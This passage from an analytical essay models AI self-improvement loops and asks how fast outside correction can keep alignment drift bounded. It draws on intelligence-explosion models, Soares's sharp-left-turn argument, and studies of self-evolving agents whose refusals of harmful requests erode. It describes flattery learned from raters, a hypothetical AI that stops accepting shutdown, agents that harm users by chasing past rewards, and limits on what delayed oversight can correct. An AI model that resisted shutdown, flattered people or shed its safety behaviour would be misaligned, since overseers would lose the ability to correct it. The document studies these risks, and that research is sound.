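The feedback gain is how much an additional unit of capability could raise research productivity. Only part of this gain reaches the next system, because some AI-generated work fails evaluation or waits for human review. The rise in difficulty is how much productivity falls as researchers use up the easier improvements. If a unit of capability could raise productivity by 30 per cent, half of that gain reaches the next system, and rising difficulty lowers productivity by 10 per cent, then R is 15 divided by 10, or 1.5. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. If capability is measured on a logarithmic scale and feedback is immediate, R is above 1 exactly when p is above 1.

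In Burtsev's basic model, adding researchers or computing power doesn't change R. They bring more feedback per year but also use up the easier improvements sooner, and the two effects scale together. Speed likewise cancels out when coupling is compared with amplification. Delay limits how fast gains can grow. At R = 2 with a six-month delay, an initial advantage can double at most once every six months, no matter how much a laboratory spends.

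Burtsev illustrates the model with two arbitrary thresholds, one for human-level AI and one for superintelligence. Going from the first to the second takes 72 years without feedback and 53 years with feedback too weak for R ever to reach 1. With three stronger feedback settings, it takes about 12 years, 2.7 years and five months. In all of these scenarios R eventually falls below 1 as research gets harder, although a new type of AI architecture could raise it again. Burtsev chose the strength of feedback to show different kinds of growth and has no direct estimates of it, so the scenarios are not forecasts.

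Measuring R at one company could also miss a runaway. Suppose two companies each have an internal R of 0.6, and each learns enough from the other to add another 0.6. Neither company's growth would run away on its own, but the pair has an R of 1.2.

### Two conditions at once

Measuring capability with a single number can also obscure a bottleneck. Jones's model implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one, which Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI finds implausible for AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

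With fixed computing power and a fixed human staff, growth accelerates indefinitely only if the AI's efficiency and the share of research tasks it can do both rise fast enough. Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, and every task is essential and needed in fixed proportion. If the entire human staff moves to the remaining tenth, research output can rise at most tenfold, however efficient the AI becomes. Automating the remaining tasks without improving efficiency also limits growth, because the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks.

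Tadepalli estimates each condition as a ratio that has to exceed 1. For efficiency, he divides its growth rate, 0.92 per year, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, which gives 1.07. At that ratio, doubling cumulative research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain acceleration. The ratio for capability is 3.45, but both estimates are very uncertain. When he draws the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49 per cent of draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the share depends on the ranges he chose.

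Tadepalli estimates the share of tasks AI can do from the length of the software and research tasks it completes in tests. This relies on the strong assumption that AI can do every research task below a certain length and none above it. Under this assumption, each doubling of that length automates about 60 per cent of the research work still left to people. But some short tasks need judgement that the tests don't measure, and people could continue to do those tasks for much longer. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and a shortage of it could stop an explosion even if both conditions hold.

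### Reading the trends

The tests come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's "time horizon" is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. According to METR figures that Tadepalli uses, the time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days since 2023. If we use the time horizon to measure capability, g was about 1.3 per year over the whole period and 1.9 since 2023.

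Faster growth might mean that AI is accelerating its own development, but developers have also been adding computing power and staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Tadepalli attributes only 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons to better algorithms. If that share is right, time horizons would double about every nine months without growth in computing power, and hiring accounts for part of even that progress.

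The slope of a capability trend therefore can't show whether growth sustains itself, just as the auditor could not tell from the deviation at one growth rate which laboratory had coupling. Burtsev argues that heavy spending can produce rapid progress while R is below 1, and that a loop with R above 1 may at first look like ordinary acceleration. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the exact growth rate of the time horizon would remove almost none of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of it, but published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of more than ten.

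The value of p also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings (p = 0) but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent (p = 1). Ord shows that rescaling doesn't affect whether growth reaches a singularity, as long as neither scale has a maximum that the other lacks. He also cautions that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR tests. Those tasks go up to 16 hours, and METR doesn't consider its current test suite usable beyond that length.

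A better test would measure how much each gain in capability speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is speeding up its work by delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though these systems cannot yet build their successors entirely on their own. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. That doesn't mean research became eight times as fast. If coding took half of researchers' time and became eight times as fast, while the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

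Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A 2.7-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. On that assumption, progress accelerates without more people or computing power if each point on the index raises research productivity by at least one part in 6.5, or about 15 per cent. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents came out. They conclude that the feedback is not currently strong enough to cause this acceleration but has been getting stronger.

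Better data could easily change this conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency across the whole development process grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which the estimated 9 per cent already exceeds. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had risen a hundredfold in six months. If research effort were growing ninefold a year while efficiency only tripled, the threshold would be about 31 per cent. The calculation also leaves out a slower loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data.

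### Friction in the loop

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI systems are improving AI research but doubts this will lead to a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects), he argues that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight, because each part of the self-improvement loop loses some of the gain.

Lambert attributes much of this loss to the difference between optimising one number and building a good model. AI agents can already lower a model's error on a fixed test, but leading researchers have to make many ideas work together without damaging the model's other abilities. He estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He recalls similar hopes for automated machine learning during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, and says the hype never changed his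 job.

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher may benefit greatly from three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to produce similar solutions. In Jones's model, this would mean a low λ. Lambert adds that people will still decide who gets expensive computing resources, although he considers this a smaller source of friction.

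Cunningham and colleagues show how narrow progress could produce a temporary spurt. Suppose a training process has two stages that initially use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the computing power needed for that stage to almost nothing, the whole process becomes at most twice as efficient. Growth would accelerate while that stage improved, then stall until AI could help with the other one.

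These arguments show how a runaway could fail, but they don't establish that it will. Lambert's limit on the number of agents applies most clearly while a person has to give each agent work. He predicts that AI managers will soon run into the same problem, but he offers no measurement of when. In a METR note (2026), Cunningham and another member of his group consider bottlenecks in data, computing power and experiments, and the possibility that AI improves only at narrow research tasks. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Tadepalli's model includes human bottlenecks, duplicated work and ideas that get harder to find, yet growth runs away in about half of his draws.

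Even if friction is strong enough to prevent a runaway, progress may still be much faster than it would be without feedback. In Burtsev's weakest feedback scenario, R never reaches 1, but superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than with no feedback. Lambert himself expects AI progress to bring "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years.

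## How improvement loops drift, and what outside correction does to the drift

The minimal model takes new deviation (δ) and amplification (μ) as given. In practice, drift has at least three sources: training on an imperfect measure, meeting situations that training didn't cover, and passing errors on to successors.

### Where drift comes from

Developers can't directly score whether a system does what they intended, so they use a correlated measure, such as human ratings or the number of tests a program passes. Training then favours whatever raises the score, including behaviour the developers would reject if they noticed it. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post written at the AI company Goodfire, gives the example of raters who reward agreeableness more than sincerity. A sincere system would sometimes displease these raters, so a system that successfully learns what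 they reward will flatter them.

A system can also behave well in every situation its developers tried and badly elsewhere, because several different aims may produce the same behaviour in training. Growing capability makes this more likely, since a system that learns to invent new technology gains options that no training example included. The review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* calls this change in circumstances a self-generated distribution shift, because the system itself causes it.

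Errors can then pass from one system to the next, since developers often train new models on the output of existing ones. Qureshi, in a podcast summary, warns that removing a misaligned model's visibly bad outputs may not keep its unwanted traits from spreading. The traits could survive in subtler patterns, stay hidden until triggered, or appear in one student model but not another. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a tighter loop, in which an agent grades its own work and trains on the results. If an attacker biases the grading, the agent rewards biased outputs, and training on them biases the grading further. An accidental bias could presumably grow in the same way, which would be amplification (μ).

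All three kinds of drift arise when a system changes or gains new options. None of them requires calendar time to pass.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the best-known argument that alignment will fail as capability grows. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted that an AI system's capabilities will at some point generalise far beyond its training, enough to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that its alignment will not. He called this a "sharp left turn".

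Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced hunger and sexual desire because they helped achieve that. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms to prevent it. Soares expects something similar from an AI system that has learned in training to let its operators switch it off. Its skill at reasoning would carry over to new domains, but its acceptance of shutdown would not, because a system can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running.

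He explains the asymmetry by the feedback each trait receives. A system can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, but nothing comparable brings its aims closer to those of its developers. The Goodfire post illustrates this with a model that has wrongly learned that the answers to logarithm problems almost always start with 2. When the model's code fails, or its simulation of a suspension bridge gives bad results, it can trace the fault and drop the belief. If it has also learned a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it, it may notice that desire too, but no failed test will show that the desire is a mistake, and the model will judge it by the values it already has.

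If this is right, errors in reasoning get corrected as capability grows, but developers have to build everything that corrects errors in aims. The break Soares predicts comes at a level of capability, so his argument does not imply a limit on the rate of growth. Slowing down would help only if people used the time to find an alignment method that survives the break. He adds that recursive self-improvement is one route to a sharp left turn but not a necessary one.

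The main reply, from the AI researchers Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, is that alignment may generalise further than capability. As *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* summarises their case, people usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still oppose making one. If an AI system can learn human preferences at all, it can learn preferences about things nobody can do yet, and it can ask when it is unsure. Pope also rejects the evolutionary analogy. Humans can pass far more information to one another than other animals can, but language models already share this advantage, so he doesn't expect AI to repeat humanity's sudden rise.

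The review traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. It argues that open-ended progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. If people take part in every round, they can give feedback on each new option as it appears, and the optimistic argument is fairly strong. If AI systems run the rounds alone, their concepts and options may change many times between checks. The review compares this to a designer who gives humans their basic drives, leaves for 100,000 years, and returns to find ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. It leans towards pessimism. It also judged that the models then available could not run the whole process alone, but warned that this judgment might soon be out of date.

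One commenter objected that if each model is only 10 per cent more capable than the last, alignment methods that work on one should usually work on the next. The reviewer replied that people today have roughly the same brains as people 100,000 years ago, yet they have gained enormous power through learning. An AI system might likewise change a great deal without anyone releasing a new model. On this view, the important quantity is how much a system changes between checks.

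Soares's prediction is hard to test in advance. He does not count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against the prediction, and he admits that today's sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late. His argument gives a reason to expect large drift but no way to estimate its size.

### A score that wears out

Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, models the first source of drift, optimisation of an imperfect measure. A system generates outputs, scores them internally and updates itself towards those that score well. Its true score comes from an external set of tests that it can't consult directly. Each update has four parts:

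update = ρ × (direction that most improves the true score) + generation noise + scoring noise + bias

The number ρ, between −1 and 1, measures how well the internal score matches the true one. Chojecki shows that, when updates are small and the bias is negligible, the true score rises on average if

ρ > (ηL/2)(ρ² + N₁ + N₂)

Here η is the size of the update and L limits how sharply the true score can curve. N₁ and N₂ are the amounts of noise in generation and scoring, relative to the useful signal. If L, N₁ and N₂ are all 1 and ρ is 0.8, the condition holds for updates smaller than about 0.61. If ρ drops to 0.4, updates must be smaller than 0.37.

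Less noisy scoring allows larger updates. Chojecki's formula implies that the limit levels off as the system averages scores from more independent judges, although he states that it grows in proportion to their number. In the example with ρ = 0.8, even perfect scoring would raise the limit only to about 0.98, because the generation noise remains. Assuming negligible bias is a more serious restriction for alignment, since a system that consistently optimises the wrong thing has this kind of bias.

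As the system optimises its internal score, it may find outputs that score well for the wrong reasons. Chojecki represents this with a rule that he presents as a heuristic:

dρ/dt ≈ −γ × (speed at which the system's parameters change)

The constant γ is the amount by which the match, ρ, falls for each unit of change. If ρ starts at 1 and γ is 0.1, ρ is 0.5 after five units of change. Speed cancels out here, as it did in the minimal model without calendar-time correction. Larger individual updates, however, raise the value of ρ needed to guarantee improvement.

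Chojecki concludes that sustained improvement requires people to refresh the internal score periodically with new human data, stronger teachers or better checks, which bring ρ back towards 1. Whether this limits the speed of growth depends on what triggers the refresh. Suppose improvement is no longer guaranteed once ρ falls below 0.3. If each refresh returns ρ to 1, the system can change by seven units before it needs another. If developers refresh the score once a year, the speed limit is seven units a year, and if they do it every three months, the limit is 28. If they refresh it after every five units of change, there is no speed limit.

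The "true score" in this model is performance on tests, which is not the same as acting as people intended. Some domains have an exact score. The rules of Go determine the winner of each finished game, which allowed the game-playing system AlphaZero to improve through self-play without human data. There are no equivalent rules for determining whether a system acted as people intended.

### The lesson of model collapse

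Studies of generative models trained on their own output give the clearest measured analogue of a loop with and without an outside signal. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained successive models on the output of their predecessors. Rare content disappeared first, and the output eventually looked little like the original data. They called this model collapse.

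Simple sampling can produce this effect. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 examples, and each generation trains on 1,000 examples from the previous one. The fact has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from the first sample, and once it is gone, no later generation can recover it. If a tenth of each training set instead comes from the original source, a lost fact has about a 10 per cent chance of returning in each generation.

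*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on their own Data* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves that repeated retraining can remain stable if the first model is accurate enough and real data make up a large enough share of each training set. The proof requires more than two-thirds real data even in the best case.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) showed that models can stay stable with a smaller share of real data, so the two-thirds condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Models collapsed when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when the output was added to the earlier data. In the paper's linear model, replacement adds the same amount of error every generation, while keeping all the data limits the total error to about 1.64 times the first generation's. If each generation adds a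 batch as large as the original, real data make up a tenth of the total once there are ten batches, and their share keeps shrinking.

These results show that an outside signal can keep a loop's errors bounded over any number of generations. Errors build up with each generation, so shortening the generations does no harm in itself if each one still gets enough real data. But if each generation needs a fixed amount of new real data, and that data arrives at a fixed rate, the rate limits how quickly generations can follow one another.

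The analogy is much less informative about values. Researchers have plenty of original text and can measure how far a model has moved away from it, but nobody has a comparable record of what people would want from a system with abilities no one has encountered before. Old examples could preserve human judgements about old situations, but Soares worries that those judgements won't guide the system in new ones. Collapse also makes a model visibly worse at its job, which gives developers a commercial reason to fix it, whereas a system can move away from its intended aims while its test scores rise.

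### Agents that stop refusing

More direct evidence comes from self-evolving agents, which improve by updating their own models, memories, tools or workflows. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such changes make agents less safe. In one experiment, a coding agent based on a large Qwen model worked on software problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. Adding those strategies to the model's context cut its refusal rate on requests for harmful code from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent and raised the success rate of attacks from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The model's parameters stayed the same, so deleting the strategies should undo this particular change.

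Changes to the parameters are harder to undo. Shao and colleagues also tested models that had trained on coding tasks they had proposed themselves, and all of them had become less safe. When the team ran the same training method on two smaller models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually. In a separate test, an agent that operates a computer lost its caution about phishing websites after training on its own curriculum.

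Another experiment tested how agents respond to an imperfect measure of success. The researchers wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and the feedback they had earned. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had worked well in the past but harmed the interests of users or others. In one case, a medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

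Before-and-after tests show that safety declined, but not why. *SEABench* (2026) objects that such failures could come from chance or from causes other than self-evolution, and offers a benchmark for identifying which ones self-evolution caused. This objection applies more to the broad claim that self-evolution makes agents unsafe than to the memory experiment, where the stored strategies were the main difference between the two conditions.

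This kind of drift can occur without harmful training examples. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents became less safe over runs of up to 800 steps, even when they learned from benign experience. The main cause was experience that emphasised carrying tasks out. Adding experience of refusing requests as a correction reduced unsafe behaviour, but it also made the agents refuse too much.

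*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* suggests two reasons why safety might erode so easily. Safety training can reduce reasoning performance, so selecting for performance favors discarding it. Safety training also seems to depend on a small set of directions in the model's parameters, which further training easily disrupts.

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, compared self-training with and without a correction for this problem, using three small models and two self-training methods. They measured refusals on 520 harmful requests that they had not used to design the correction. Without the correction, refusal rates fell from 96–99 per cent to 70–75 per cent over 500 steps. Most of the decline came in the first 200 steps, and the rates then levelled off. Deviation was bounded over this run, but at a level few developers would accept.

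Liu and colleagues' correction penalises changes during training to a set of internal features, fewer than 2 per cent of the total, that cause the model to refuse harmful requests. They report that this preserved safety better than rewarding safe answers did, with little loss of capability. Because the penalty applies at every update, it is a simple form of coupling.

They also prove a conditional guarantee. If a measure of change in the protected features stays below ε, the average probability of refusal changes by at most C√ε, where C is a constant. Halving this bound therefore requires cutting ε to a quarter. But the method identifies the features only once, in the original model, and is then meant to keep them as they were. It can preserve the model's existing refusals, but it doesn't check whether the original model refused the right things. It may also miss dangers that arise only as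 the model becomes more capable.

### Bounded drift without a comparison

*SAHOO* reports a more successful result, in which quality improved while measured drift stayed below its limit. A model with eight billion parameters attempted 189 tasks, split equally among coding, mathematics and truthfulness. It then tried to improve its answers over up to 20 cycles, each time using feedback on its previous answer, including any rules it had broken. Average quality rose by 18.3 per cent on code, 16.8 per cent on mathematics and 3.8 per cent on truthfulness. Average drift in the three areas was between 0.32 and 0.35, below the limit of 0.44, and levelled off after three to five cycles.

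The study never ran the loop without safeguards. It calls that comparison "implicit" and assumes that an uncorrected loop would drift much more, but drift might have levelled off anyway as the model ran out of ways to improve its answers. The drift index also compares each new answer with the first one in meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution, so correcting a wrong answer can count as drift, while leaving a bad answer unchanged counts as stability. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5 per cent in one passage and 91.5 per cent in another, though its count of 173 out of 189 matches the higher figure.

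*SAHOO* also derives a condition for bounded drift. If q is the average quality gain per cycle, expected drift changes approximately as follows:

next drift = L × (current drift + q)

Here L measures how strongly changes in quality lead to drift, which is different from Chojecki's L. If L is below 1, drift settles at Lq/(1 − L). With q = 0.1, drift settles at 0.1 when L is 0.5 but at 0.9 when L is 0.9. Time in the equation is measured in cycles, so a faster loop reaches the same level sooner. The plateau in the experiment is consistent with L below 1, but drift was still trending upward in 68 of the 189 tasks.

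### The missing speed experiment

Some of these experiments compare different forms of correction, but none of the comparisons crosses them with different growth rates.

| Comparison | Did correction vary? | Did speed vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues: before and after self-evolution | No | No |
| *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*: adding refusal experience | Yes | No |
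| Liu and colleagues: with and without protected features | Yes | No |
| *SAHOO*: repeated cycles with safeguards | No | No |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues: replacing or keeping earlier data | Yes | No |

Running more training steps is different from growing faster. A longer run gives drift more chances to build up, but it may also include more correction.

Researchers could test for a ceiling with small models like those in Liu and colleagues' study. In one set of runs, a model could make 10, 100 or 1,000 self-training updates before each identical round of safety training, which would imitate faster growth with correction on a fixed schedule. In another set, safety training could increase in proportion to the number of updates, which would imitate coupling. The researchers would then compare deviation at equal levels of capability, so that a run wouldn't look safer just because it had improved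 less. The results might not apply to much more capable systems, or to deviations other than a failure to refuse, but researchers could use them to estimate k and κ separately for at least one real loop.

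## Why slow correction sets a ceiling on growth

The minimal model assumes that correction takes effect immediately. If it instead takes effect τ years after a deviation arises, a simple version of the model becomes

de/dt = μg·e(t) − K·e(t − τ)

The first term is amplification, as before. The second is correction, which now has a strength of K per year and acts on the deviation as it was τ years ago. The equation leaves out new drift (δ), which affects where the deviation settles but not whether it settles.

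*Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) proves that an equation of this form is unstable if μgτ is 1 or more, however strong the correction. With μ = 1 and a six-month delay, g has to stay below 2, so capability must take more than about 4.2 months to double. Correction therefore has to take effect before capability has grown 2.7-fold, or 1.65-fold if μ were 2.

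The limit exists because delayed correction of this kind can lower the long-run growth rate of deviation by at most 1/τ per year. With a six-month delay, the most it can subtract is 2 per year, so deviation grows without bound if amplification adds more than that. In the earlier example, where a fix takes six months and capability doubles every month, amplification with μ = 1 adds about 8.3 per year.

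### Why stronger correction overshoots

A developer can't always make up for a late correction with a stronger one, because a strong correction based on old information can push a system from one fault into the opposite one. For example, a model that was too willing to help with dangerous requests can become too quick to refuse harmless ones, or the reverse.

Suppose a model has been 10 units too lenient for some time, and nothing amplifies this deviation. Each month, its developers make it stricter by 30 per cent of the deviation shown by an audit from six months earlier. By the fourth month the model is already too strict, but the audits still show it as too lenient, so the developers keep making it stricter. After ten months it is 14.6 units too strict. The developers then overcorrect in the other direction, and by month 22 it is 19.7 units too lenient. If they had corrected only 5 per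 cent of the reported deviation each month, the deviation would have shrunk towards zero without overshooting.

Amplification makes this harder, because correction that is too weak also fails. Kunisch and Rodrigues give the longest delay that a correction of strength K can tolerate:

longest delay = arccos(μg/K) / √(K² − (μg)²)

For μg = 1, this is about 11 months when K is 1.1, seven months when K is 2 and less than two months when K is 10. As growth speeds up, the range of workable strengths narrows from both sides. The table shows that range for a six-month delay and μ = 1. The last column adds new drift of δ = 0.1 per unit of growth, as in the minimal model.

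| Growth rate g | Capability doubles every | Workable strength K | Deviation settles no lower than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 0.5 to 2.8 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 8 months | 1.0 to 2.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 months | 1.5 to 2.3 | 0.20 |
| 1.8 | 4.6 months | 1.8 to 2.1 | 0.60 |
| 2 or more | 4.2 months or less | none | never settles |

If people can tolerate a deviation of at most 0.3, the ceiling is therefore about 1.6, not 2. Even that is optimistic, because the levels in the last column require the strongest workable correction, and at that strength the swings take a very long time to die out.

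Delay also weakens the coupling claim. Without delay, the minimal model had no ceiling on g when μ = 1, k = 1 and κ = 1.2, which makes K equal to 1 + 1.2g. If all of that correction arrives six months late, deviation no longer settles once g passes about 1.2, a doubling every seven months. Above that rate, the correction added by growth is too strong for its delay. The developers could correct more gently, but no choice of K would work above g = 2. Removing the ceiling therefore requires a shorter delay as well as a large κ.

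### Correcting a forecast

The limit of μgτ = 1 applies to correction in simple proportion to an old measurement. Control theory, the study of how to steer systems by feedback, offers methods that can do better. *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019) considers linear controllers that can also use the history of the measurements. It gives an example in which the longest tolerable delay is 2/p − 2/z, where p is the rate at which the uncorrected system runs away and z reflects its tendency to respond to a correction in the wrong direction at first. That delay is about 18.3 time units, while 1/p is 9.3. If AI systems had no such wrong-way response, the limit would be μgτ = 2, and a six-month delay would allow capability to double about every two months.

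A controller that knows the delay can do better still by acting on a forecast. In Kunisch and Rodrigues's method, the controller estimates the current state from a limited number of sensors, predicts the state at the time the correction will take effect, and corrects for that predicted state. In principle, this removes the ceiling that delay sets on growth. An AI developer with a six-month delay would start correcting today the faults it expects the system to have in six months.

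Forecasting needs a good model of how the system changes, and nobody has one for the aims of AI systems. Errors in the forecast also grow with the deviation. With μ = 1, g = 4 and a six-month delay, an error of 0.1 in the estimate of today's deviation grows to 0.74 in the forecast. A sharp left turn of the kind Soares predicts would be harder to forecast, since the new faults would not follow from the old ones. Forecasting is promising for gradual, well-measured drift, such as the steady decline in refusals during self-training, but it helps much less with faults that first appear at a new level of capability.

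### A limit on information

Correcting a system requires information about it, however good the method. In control theory, the data-rate theorem states the minimum rate at which that information must arrive. In *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, Nair, Evans and colleagues ask how few bits of feedback per unit of time are enough to stabilise a given system. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits versions of the theorem to Tatikonda and Mitter and, for noisy systems, to Nair and Evans.

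*The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues, 2016) states the theorem for a system whose deviation grows continuously at rate A. The controller must receive at least A/ln 2 bits per unit of time. If A is μg, this minimum is one bit for each doubling of the deviation.

Suppose, for example, that overseers know only that a deviation lies between −1 and 1, and that it doubles every four months if nobody corrects it. After four months, it could be anywhere between −2 and 2. One yes-or-no answer, such as whether it is positive, provides one bit and halves the range. The overseers can then shift the system so that the remaining range is again −1 to 1. Because the deviation doubles three times a year, they need at least three bits a year to keep the range from growing, and a fourth to halve it every year.

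Three bits a year is a trivial amount, but a complex system can deviate in many independent ways, and the requirements add up. If n kinds of deviation all grow at the rate μg, and people supply R useful bits of feedback a year, the growth rate can't exceed

g = R ln 2 / (nμ)

Suppose people make ten million judgements a year, each providing one useful bit, and a system has a million independent kinds of deviation with μ = 1. The ceiling is 6.9 per year, or a doubling of capability about every five weeks. With ten million kinds of deviation, it is 0.69, or one doubling a year. Nobody knows a realistic value for n, or how many useful bits a human judgement provides, so the formula can't yet give a speed limit for real AI development.

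This is still a more robust argument for a ceiling than the delay condition, because better use of the same feedback can't remove the ceiling. If human attention is fixed and people are the only source of feedback, any amplification implies a ceiling. The theorem understates the requirement in one respect, because it assumes the sensor measures the system perfectly, while tests of AI systems miss faults.

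The theorem is less certain to hold in nonlinear systems, where deviation does not grow in proportion to its size. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* emphasises that in these systems, correcting a small deviation and stabilising the system from any starting point are fundamentally different problems. A feedback rate high enough to correct small deviations may therefore be too low to correct a large one.

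Delay also affects how much information overseers need to send. Khojasteh and colleagues study a sensor that sends a message as soon as an error reaches a set size. If the message arrives immediately, its timing reveals the size of the error, and any positive transmission rate can keep the system stable. As the delay grows, the timing becomes less informative, and past a critical delay the required rate rises. It equals the data-rate theorem's minimum when the delay is one doubling time of the deviation, and exceeds it for longer delays. If uncorrected deviation doubled every four months, alarms that took more than four months to reach the developers would have to carry information at a higher rate than the theorem's minimum.

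### Feedback that carries too little

In *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025), the independent researcher Wenjun Cao applies a related argument to human feedback on language models. Cao divides feedback into two steps. People first turn what they want into a judgement, then express it as a rating, a comparison or a comment. Each step can pass on only a limited amount of information, so the step with the lower capacity limits how much the model can learn about what people want in a given case.

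In the simplest version, the model has to identify one of M equally likely targets, and each answer is either right or wrong. If the feedback carries at most C bits, then

error rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂M

With 1,024 targets and 4 bits of feedback, the model must be wrong at least half the time. With about a million targets and the same 4 bits, it must be wrong at least three-quarters of the time. Reducing the error rate to 10 per cent takes at least 8 bits for 1,024 targets and at least 17 for about a million.

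Cao proves that more training examples can't lower this floor. They may teach the model to interpret feedback better, but they can't supply information that is missing from the feedback on the case at hand. Asking people several different questions about the same case could lower the floor, because the feedback on that case would then contain more bits, which counts as higher capacity.

Cao also suggests why models develop some familiar faults. Once a model has learned all it can about people's wishes from the feedback, further training may teach it the quirks of the feedback instead, such as raters' fondness for flattery. This explanation fits the evidence that training on imperfect measures produces drift, but Cao offers no experiment to test it.

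The model contains no time, growth rate or delay, so it doesn't imply a speed limit by itself. If more capable systems face more possible targets and the feedback doesn't improve, error rises with capability, however fast capability grows. A speed limit follows only if people can improve the feedback at a fixed pace. Suppose each doubling of capability doubles the number of targets, and the feedback gains two bits a year. Capability could then double only about twice a year without pushing the error floor above 10 per cent. Cao lists measuring feedback capacity as a priority for future work, so nobody can yet say which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

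### When the target moves

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* appears to support the view that speed matters more than the strength of alignment. In its basic model, the lag described earlier is the gap between a user's values and an AI assistant's picture of them, which settles at

gap = v / λ

Here v is how fast social norms change, and λ is the rate at which the assistant updates its picture of the user. The paper's "alignment strength" has no effect on the gap.

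But this paper uses the term in an unusual way, to mean how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards the user's past values. The closest counterpart to correction is λ, and doubling λ halves the gap. So the result doesn't show that stronger correction is useless.

The drift is also different because, in the model, society's norms move, the user slowly adapts to them, and the assistant follows the user. The assistant never develops aims of its own. With the default settings, the formulas give a gap of 0.02 between user and assistant. The user's values lag 0.08 behind the norms, compared with 0.04 if the assistant had no influence. If the assistant's pull were five times as strong, the user's lag would be 0.24, but the gap would still be 0.02.

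This matters for correction because people often judge an AI system by whether its answers agree with their own views. If the system influences those views, agreement can stay high while both the system and the people move further from the views the people would otherwise have held. The paper calls a version of this a "trust trap", in which people keep relying on an assistant that shares their outdated values. It assumes that adapting to current norms is an improvement, but acknowledges that this fails when the norms become harmful.

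The independence from alignment strength no longer holds once people can influence the norms. In an extended version of the model, an assistant that holds its users back also slows change in society. When institutions respond as quickly as users learn and the other settings stay at their defaults, norms change at a third of their original speed. The gap between user and assistant also shrinks to a third of its original size, although nobody has improved the assistant.

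Only part of the result transfers to AI takeoff. The basic model has no amplification, so the gap stays finite at any constant speed of change. The model could still support a ceiling on growth based on how large a gap people tolerate. If AI progress made norms change in proportion to g while assistants kept updating at the same rate, the gap would also rise in proportion to g, and at a high enough g it would exceed what people could accept. Faster updating would prevent this, but the paper warns that very rapid updating could cause oscillations, as one would expect if the updates arrived late.

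### Measured delays

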